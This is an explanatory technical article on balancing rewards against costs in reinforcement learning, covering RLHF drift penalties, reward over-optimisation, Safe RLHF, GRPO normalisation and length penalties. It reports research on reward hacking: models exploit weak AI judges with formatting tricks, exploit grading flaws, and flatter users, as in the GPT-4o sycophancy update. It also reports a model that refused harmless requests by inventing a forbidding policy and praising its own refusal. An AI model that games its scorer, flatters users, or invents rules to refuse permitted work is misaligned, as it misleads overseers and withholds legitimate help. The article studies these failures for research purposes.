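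Inferred weights are also difficult to check. *QuickLAP* (2025) tests its method in a driving simulator against "true" weights that the researchers set, including 50 for other cars and 40 for traffic cones. Such a test can show that a method recovers the chosen weights, but not that those weights are desirable. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards, and a designer can calculate kilometres per collision as easily for an inferred weight as for a hand-picked one.

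### When the objectives are learned too

So far the designer has known what to measure but not how to weight it. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) asked what comparisons reveal when the objectives are also unknown. They let people answer that the first trip is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat the last answer, which many systems discard, as a sign that the objectives conflict, as when one trip is faster and the other safer.

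In their model, the probability of each answer depends on the total difference between the trips across all objectives and on how unevenly that difference is spread. Suppose trip A is 3 units better than trip B on speed and 1 unit worse on safety. The total is 2 and the gap between the objectives is 4. Both numbers would be the same if A were 1 unit worse on speed and 3 units better on safety. So even unlimited answers can't show which of the two learned objectives is speed and which is safety.

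They also cannot show how severe the conflict is. Differences of 5 and −3 total 2, just as 3 and −1 do, but the gap between them is 8 rather than 4. A person half as sensitive to conflict would give the same answers for 5 and −3 as the first person gives for 3 and −1.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. If the true differences in speed, safety and comfort are 2, −1 and −1, then 0, 1.73 and −1.73 have the same total and the same spread. The computer can apply the matching rotation to every comparison, so each learned objective may be a blend of the true ones.

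The total is identifiable whenever the model is right and the comparisons are varied enough, so a designer who only wants the policy that best fits people's overall judgments can still find it. Problems arise if the designer later wants to change the balance between objectives. With two learned objectives, any positive weights still give a policy on the true Pareto front, but raising one weight could make the car either safer or faster. With three, some weights give policies that are only approximately on the front. Asking people to judge speed and safety separately would avoid the confusion, because the designer would know which answers belong to which objective.

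## Chat models weighing approval against drift

Nobody has a formula for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers often fit the preference reward to people's comparisons of answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores any answer, and then train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

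The cost is drift, meaning how far the chat model has moved from the model it was before this stage of training. The starting model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and the reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its own training data. Developers measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the DoorKey gridworld it compared an action's outcomes with the designer's preferred ones, but here it compares two models' probabilities of giving each answer. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and r(y) is the answer's score, the training signal for one prompt is

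Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is P and the second is C. (Most papers write β for λ.) According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often estimate C for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

### How the weight reshapes the answers

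The best policy at a given λ has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logs to get r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, and substitute that into the training signal. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

λ log Z − λD(π‖π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. In other words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results.

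Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores of 0 and 1.

| λ | Multiplier for the second answer | Its new probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The thermostat switched suddenly from one policy to another, but these probabilities change smoothly because each further shift away from the starting model adds a larger penalty than the last. So a fixed λ can select a mixture of answers, which no fixed weight could do in the two-state problem.

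λ again depends on the units of the score. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 means that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, or with odds of 2.7 to 1. At λ = 1, training multiplies that answer's odds by the same 2.7. At λ = 0.1 it multiplies them by 22,026, so a preference that people express only 73% of the time becomes close to a certainty in the model.

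*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, under this formula, this kind of training cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, however high its score.

### When the score is flawed

If the reward model were always right, a lower λ would always give better answers on average. But it might overrate flattery. For example, an ordinary answer might start with probability 0.9 and score 0, a useful one might start with probability 0.099 and score 1, and a flattering one might start with probability 0.001 and score 2, although it is really worth 0.

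| λ | Ordinary | Useful | Flattering | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 2.00 |

Only the useful answer has worth, so the model's true quality is the probability in the "useful" column. It peaks at 0.62 when λ is about 0.29, and by λ = 0.1 it is far below its starting value of 0.099. The average score keeps rising as λ falls, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong. This is over-optimisation, and it makes λ much harder to choose. If the score measured quality perfectly, setting λ too low would do no harm.

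*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in real language models. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained chat models on the smaller models' scores and used the large model to score the resulting answers.

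The true score rose and then fell as the chat model drifted, following the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

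At a given divergence, models trained with the penalty scored higher with the small reward model, but their true scores were not measurably higher. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to that of stopping training early, and they left it out of their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

Everett's theorem helps to explain this, because it guarantees the highest *measured* reward for a given amount of drift, not the highest true reward.

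### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions under which the penalty fails completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly the probability of an error in the score falls as the error gets larger. This probability falls at least exponentially in a *light-tailed* distribution and more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one.

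Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t². A model can raise that chance to 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to its average score. This requires a divergence of only 0.006 at t = 1,000, and about 0.00001 at t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore gain the same extra score with almost no drift by making the errors rarer and larger, without improving its answers. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 1 at either value of t.

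When errors are heavy-tailed, the sum Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every λ, so raising λ does not help. Many developers adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a target, but Kwa and colleagues expect this would probably leave true quality no better than at the start. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, lowering λ can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

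In tests of two public reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even after an automated search for high-scoring text, using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply. Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary over-optimisation.

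### Whether developers still use the penalty

Developers now differ on whether to penalise drift. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the penalised objective as standard in modern training, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better performance without the penalty. The choice depends largely on where the score comes from. For mathematics and similar tasks, a simple program can often check the final answer, so there is no reward model to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

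Dropping the penalty may cause problems. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often leads to incoherent output. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that the optimum is degenerate without the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also tried *gradient regularisation*, an alternative that steers training towards policies whose score changes little when the network's parameters change slightly. They argue that reward models are more accurate for such policies. The first column of figures gives the share of chat answers that an AI judge preferred to reference answers, and the other two give accuracy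 on school mathematics problems.

| Training | Chat, reward model (3B) | Maths, AI judge's score (1.5B) | Maths, rule-based score (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| Divergence penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

The penalty made the most difference when a weak AI judge supplied the score. In a similar run without a penalty, the model learned to exploit its judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. With rule-based scoring, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy and had almost no effect on a larger one. Only the last column averages several runs, but the results fit the theory that a drift penalty helps most when the score is easy to exploit.

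In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on scores from 0 to 9, given by a judge that answered without reasoning first. At every weight on drift they tried, from 0 to 0.1, the model learned to exploit the judge, while its score from a stronger judge fell.

Their weights aren't directly comparable with Ackermann and colleagues' because their algorithm divides each prompt's scores by the standard deviation of those scores. With λ = 0.1, a unit of divergence offsets 0.2 points of score if the standard deviation is 2 points, but only 0.05 if it is 0.5 points. The trade-off between score and divergence therefore varies from prompt to prompt and can change during training.

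Liu and colleagues also found that a stronger AI judge can be an unreliable standard of truth. Chat models trained with judges that reason before scoring scored very highly with the stronger judge, but one did so by refusing harmless requests, inventing a policy that forbade them and then praising its own refusal. This also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat the reference model in creative writing about 90% of the time. A rising "true" score in such an experiment can therefore be another case of over-optimisation.

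### Distance and direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the penalty limits how far the model moves, but not in which direction. In the example with three answers, a λ high enough to suppress flattery also holds back the useful answer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in coding tasks. Without a penalty, the model exploited a flaw in the grading 49.8% of the time under the instructions used in training. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

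One alternative is to correct the score itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use a reward model that gives a range of possible scores for each answer, and replace r with

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where E is the average over that range. If an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, its plain average is 1. The corrected score is 0.57 at λ = 1 and 0.17 at λ = 0.25, so the correction grows as the drift penalty weakens. It depends on the reward model recognising its own uncertainty, and does nothing about errors made with confidence.

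Another proposal is to penalise drift only where the starting model is worth preserving. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the penalty among correct answers and leaves training free to change the incorrect ones. The method requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

Some developers instead reset the reference during training, so that the penalty measures drift from a recent version of the model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ), so the optimum after four rounds at λ = 1 is the same as after one round at λ = 0.25. In practice the results can differ. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised one small model's success rate in a summarisation task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single penalty weight did as well.

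How much drift is safe also depends on the data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it justifies about twice the drift but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. A developer who gathers more data but keeps the old λ may therefore be holding the model back.

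### One weighting for many users

Even an accurate score can combine several qualities in proportions that suit some people and not others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways of handling this. A developer can choose one weighting and train the model on it, or keep a broadly capable model, generate several answers and pick the best one for each user.

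Suppose one answer is thorough and another brief, and the starting model gives each half the time. Training puts a weight of 0.6 on thoroughness and 0.4 on brevity, so the thorough answer scores 0.6 and the brief one 0.4. At λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the thorough answer 88% of the time. For users who share the training weights, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.58. For users with the opposite weights, it falls from 0.5 to 0.42, although the brief answer scores 0.6 by their weights. As λ shrinks, their average approaches 0.4.

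Gans proves that such a loss, which he calls a "capability tax", always appears at a small enough λ if the two weightings have different best answers. A higher λ reduces the loss by keeping more of the starting model's variety, but it makes the answers worse for users whom the training weights suit.

Gans's comparison favours choosing afterwards because it assumes the system can see every possible answer and knows exactly what the user wants. Generating many answers takes time and computing power, and an answer with a probability of 0.001 would take a thousand attempts on average to appear. Gans accepts that training can be better when generating answers takes too much of either. He also shows that if the score is accurate and everyone has the same objective, training on the score improves the average result at any λ.

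### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, millions of people could see ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions because OpenAI had changed the reward signals used to train it. The change came in an update to the GPT-4o model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April and finished releasing the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about a day.

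OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

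OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points less on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the frank answer leads by 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by the same amount. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and λ = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability of flattery from 12% to 88%. A drift penalty gives little protection against this, because flattery is common in ordinary writing and the starting model probably produces it already.

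OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the ratings are good.

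OpenAI also acknowledged in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

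## A language model scored for helpfulness and charged for harm

If a user asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. An annotator who has to pick the better answer must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and a reward model trained on such picks learns that tradeoff without anyone stating it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this example to argue for asking annotators about helpfulness and harm separately. They trained one model to score helpfulness (P) and another to score harm (C), then compared fixed values of λ with a λ that adjusts during training.

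### Two judgments per answer

Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of the safety judgments, but on only 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference. Random answers would agree half the time, so the gains from asking separately are larger than they look. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

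### A cost with a zero point

Comparisons reveal only differences between answers, which is enough for a reward, but a limit on harm needs an absolute scale. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as on the comparisons. They imagined a borderline answer with a cost of exactly 0, and treated each unsafe label as a judgment that the answer was more harmful than the borderline one. The predicted probability that an answer is unsafe is then

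1/(1 + e^(−C))

which is 50% at a cost of 0, 88% at 2 and 12% at −2. On test data the cost model classified 96% of answers correctly in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. Their λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and they divided each policy update by 1 + λ so that a high λ shifts the balance between the objectives without making the updates larger.

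### Seven fixed weights

For comparison, they trained models on P − λC with the weight λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 over-optimised helpfulness to the detriment of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than the adjusted weight.

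Both scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, so at λ = 1, a helpfulness advantage that 73% of annotators would notice exactly offsets a harm disadvantage that 73% would notice.

In theory, a perfect learner should have done as well with some fixed weight λ as with the adjusted one. The training signal included a penalty on drift from the starting model, which makes the best policy change smoothly with λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such a penalty, the best policy under an average-cost limit is also the best policy at one particular fixed λ, as long as some policy can keep its average cost strictly below the limit.

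The adjusted weight could have done better because the right value lay between two of the seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so how λ changes during training can affect the result, and training runs differ by chance. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting λ finds a decent balance in one run instead of seven, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it.

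### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the whole process three times. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness, as judged by human raters, rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons with the original.

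The adjusted weight was only one cause. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, called *red-teaming*, and added the successful prompts to the training data. Dai and colleagues credit this with making the models less harmful. Each round also used new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models, and the limit was stricter after the first round. A tenth of the red-team prompts went into the evaluation set, so the test partly resembled the training.

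Alpaca-7B was also easy to improve, since more than half of its answers to these prompts were harmful. The same method might improve a current chat model much less. Dai and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A more basic weakness of a limit on average cost is that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give the example of a model that answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0, but the second answer is still harmful. An especially cautious answer to one user does not reduce the harm of giving another user instructions for a crime.

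One experiment started with a model that already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer.

They fix this by replacing C with max(C, 0) for each answer, so that a very safe answer can't offset the cost of unsafe ones. λ rises, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. The table shows their results for Alpaca-7B. The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to different sets of prompts.

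| Training | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Average limit (Safe RLHF) | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Penalty on each unsafe answer | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

The average cost under Safe RLHF was −12.5, far below the limit, yet almost one answer in ten was unsafe. The cost model's figures probably make both methods look safer than they are, because that model also supplied the training signal. In GPT-4's evaluation, more than a quarter of the answers were still unsafe even with the new penalty.

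*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) keeps a constraint but applies it to the whole distribution of costs. The trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee.

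### A fixed penalty above a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed weight, but applied it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit d:

P − λ max(C − d, 0)

The two-state problem, in which the agent should move one time in three, shows why this can work where an ordinary weight fails. The limit there is 0, and the table uses λ = 2.

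| Policy | P | C | P − 2C | P − 2 max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always move | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| move one time in three | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never move | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under the ordinary weighted sum, the best policy is never to move. With the threshold, the intended policy is best for any λ above 1. Spending below the limit carries no penalty, so the agent has a reason to use its whole budget. Above the limit, each extra unit adds more penalty than reward. The designer therefore needs only a high enough weight, rather than an exact one. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a single reward can't express a spending limit, because the penalty depends on the average over all episodes and no individual action has a fixed penalty.

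Pandit and colleagues also prove a general bound. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the optimal policy's average cost from exceeding the limit by more than ε. A policy that exceeded it by more than ε would incur a penalty greater than R_max, making its net score negative, while any policy within the limit has a net score of at least zero. Their theorem allows negative helpfulness scores too, but the weight must then be twice as large. The optimal policy is at least as helpful as the most helpful policy that obeys the limit.

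The weight still needed tuning. With values between 3 and 10, many answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe. With a weight of 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped sharply. Once the weight was high enough, raising it further wouldn't make an exact optimum less helpful. The drop may have occurred because training estimates the average cost from small batches. Only batches over the limit trigger a correction, which is strong, so the model's average cost could drift well below the limit.

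They also replaced the cost model with one that learns only from safety labels. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so when a model learns from both, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe answer can then get a cost above zero because annotators ranked it as slightly more harmful than another safe answer. For example, Safe RLHF's cost model flagged a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith instead of picking a lock.

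On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the old cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. Their design, trained on the same data, flagged only 22 of the safe answers and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. By these figures, the old model was 58% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues reported.

To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and asked people to judge its answers. The table gives the share of answers judged safe.

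| Cost model | Adjusted weight | Threshold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The new penalty alone added 6 points and the new cost model alone added 11, while the two together added 30. Measuring harm better did more than improving the weighting rule, and the penalty helped more when harm was measured better. The prompts came from a dataset that Pandit and colleagues built to target the old cost model's weaknesses, which probably widened the gap. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half.

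The penalty still depends on the average cost, so the model with costs of −10 and 5 would receive no penalty. Pandit and colleagues chose to use an average, arguing that enforcing the limit on every answer would make training brittle.

### Normalising before weighing

Many developers now train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this distorts the trade-off set by λ if the algorithm combines reward and cost before normalising, because whichever varies more within the group has more influence. When rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and costs have one of 0.5, the reward counts four times as much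 as the cost at λ = 1. In another group, the ratio could be reversed.

To fix this, Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and the cost separately, then apply λ. λ then multiplies a cost measured in standard deviations, so the penalty for a violation depends on how common violations are. If one of 16 attempts collides, its cost is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, but if 8 collide, the cost of each is only 1 above. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the original objective and defend it as more stable.

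They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the car has an at-fault collision or leaves the road.

| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 |
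| Adjusted weights, joint normalisation | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adjusted weights, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Adjusted weights, older algorithm | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The fixed weights made the car drive worse than before training, though Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of them. PPO, the older algorithm, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, did best on the synthetic scenes. On school mathematics, where the constraint was on correctness, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 89.1% of problems, against 88.7% with the new method and 76.8% with a method that normalises separately but sets no limits.

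*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms that must complete a task without touching obstacles. The robot practises inside a learned video simulator, so its mistakes cause no damage. It finished 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best earlier method. When the obstacles were in new places, the rates were almost the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

Although λ was adjusted during training, the results still depended on its starting value. On one task, a starting value of 0.1 led to 38% safe success, 0.2 to 58% and 0.6 to 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and with the researchers' settings, a cost 0.1 over the limit raises λ by 0.005 per update, so λ had little time to move away from a poor starting value. In a separate test that started at 0.3, keeping λ fixed raised task success from 60% to 68% and lowered safe success only slightly, from 48%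 to 46%, even though the purpose of adjusting λ is safety.

### Weighing at the time of use

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply λ when it answers. The model writes several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times its cost. To choose λ, they score sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the value at which the average cost just meets the limit. The search is quick because a higher λ never raises the average cost of the optimum.

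This gave λ = 0.6 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With λ = 0 the selected answers were very harmful, and with λ = 2 they were less helpful and only marginally safer. A developer can change the limit without retraining, but the model must generate several answers for every request. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety in the tests.

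Selection also makes it easy to apply a threshold to each answer instead of to the average. Pandit and colleagues did this with ten answers per prompt. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected answers safe, compared with 49 of 80 for Safe RLHF.

The results in Chittepu and colleagues' tests depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the selected answers, its scores barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separately trained reward and cost models, so it seems to have rated general quality both times. This casts some doubt on the test of seven fixed weights, which also used a GPT model, GPT-4, as the judge. GPT-4 could evidently tell the extreme weights apart, but comparing the adjusted weight with fixed weights of 1 and 2 requires a finer distinction.

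## Reasoning models charged for every token

A computer can count an answer's tokens exactly, whereas people have to judge how harmful the answer is. A length penalty therefore has a cost term with almost no measurement error, but it can still do a lot of damage.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at far greater length than the question needs. Every token takes computing time, so developers have a reason to subtract a little from the reward for each one. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had already learned to solve school mathematics problems step by step. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 per token, so P is correctness, C is length and λ is 0.005. The training signal also included a drift penalty with a weight of 0.04. After fifty training steps, the average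 answer on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

At this λ, one percentage point of accuracy is worth two tokens. On GSM8K, the model lost 18.3 points, worth about 37 tokens, but used 49 fewer tokens. Its average reward, excluding the drift penalty, rose from 0.15 to 0.21, so training succeeded by the designers' chosen measure. The table gives the same calculation for all four test sets.

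| Test set | Accuracy and tokens at the start | Accuracy and tokens at step 50 | Reward at the start | Reward at step 30 | Reward at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 | 35.6%, 29.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 | 8.1%, 39.5 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1 | 54.3%, 16.6 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3 | 83.9%, 17.7 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

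On GSM-Hard, the model's reward was below 0 at every stage, so an empty answer, which scores 0, would have done better. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model that answers without any working, and it got 21.2% of the GSM8K problems right. Ignoring the few tokens in the answer itself, that version would earn 0.21, about as much as the shortened model and more than the original. The original would earn more than the shortened model only if λ were below about 0.0037 on GSM8K and 0.0012 on GSM-Hard. At λ = 0.005, two tokens count as much as a percentage point of accuracy. Few designers would knowingly accept that trade, but they might overlook it because 0.005 looks small.

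SVAMP and MultiArith, the two easier sets, fit this account less well. Their rewards fell between steps 30 and 50, so training kept shortening the answers after this had stopped raising the reward. Some of this may be spillover, since the same model handles easy and hard questions. But the training algorithm can also push much harder for short answers on easy questions than λ implies.

### How the weight cancels

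The algorithm was GRPO, which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. As a formula, the score is

(reward − group average) / group spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose every answer in the group is correct. An answer of length L then has a reward of 1 − λL. If the average length is M, the answer differs from the group's average reward by −λ(L − M). The spread of the rewards is λ times the spread of the lengths. Dividing one by the other gives

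score = −(L − M) / (spread of the lengths)

and λ has disappeared. Four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens score 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 0.005 or 0.000005. Lengths of 100, 101, 102 and 103 would produce the same four scores. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, make the general point that this division absorbs any constant that multiplies all the rewards. (Many implementations add a tiny number to the spread, which matters only when λ is extremely small.) The same thing happens to any cost that the designer subtracts in this way, including a charge for tool calls.

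When some answers are wrong, λ matters again. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is wrong, λ is 0.0001, and lengths typically differ from the average by 100 tokens. Correctness alone has a spread of 0.33, so being 100 tokens longer than average lowers an answer's score by only about 0.03. If the model learns to get the eighth answer right as well, the same 100 tokens lower the score by 1. The effective length penalty has grown more than thirtyfold with the same λ.

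A model trained this way would probably keep shortening its answers to easy questions until some of them start to fail. Groups would then contain both right and wrong answers, and correctness would dominate again. This limits the damage but leaves the model's answers close to the length at which they start to fail. The problem is worse on the hardest questions if wrong answers are also penalized for length, as they were in the Llama experiment. λ then cancels in groups where every answer is wrong, so training pushes the model at full strength towards shorter wrong answers.

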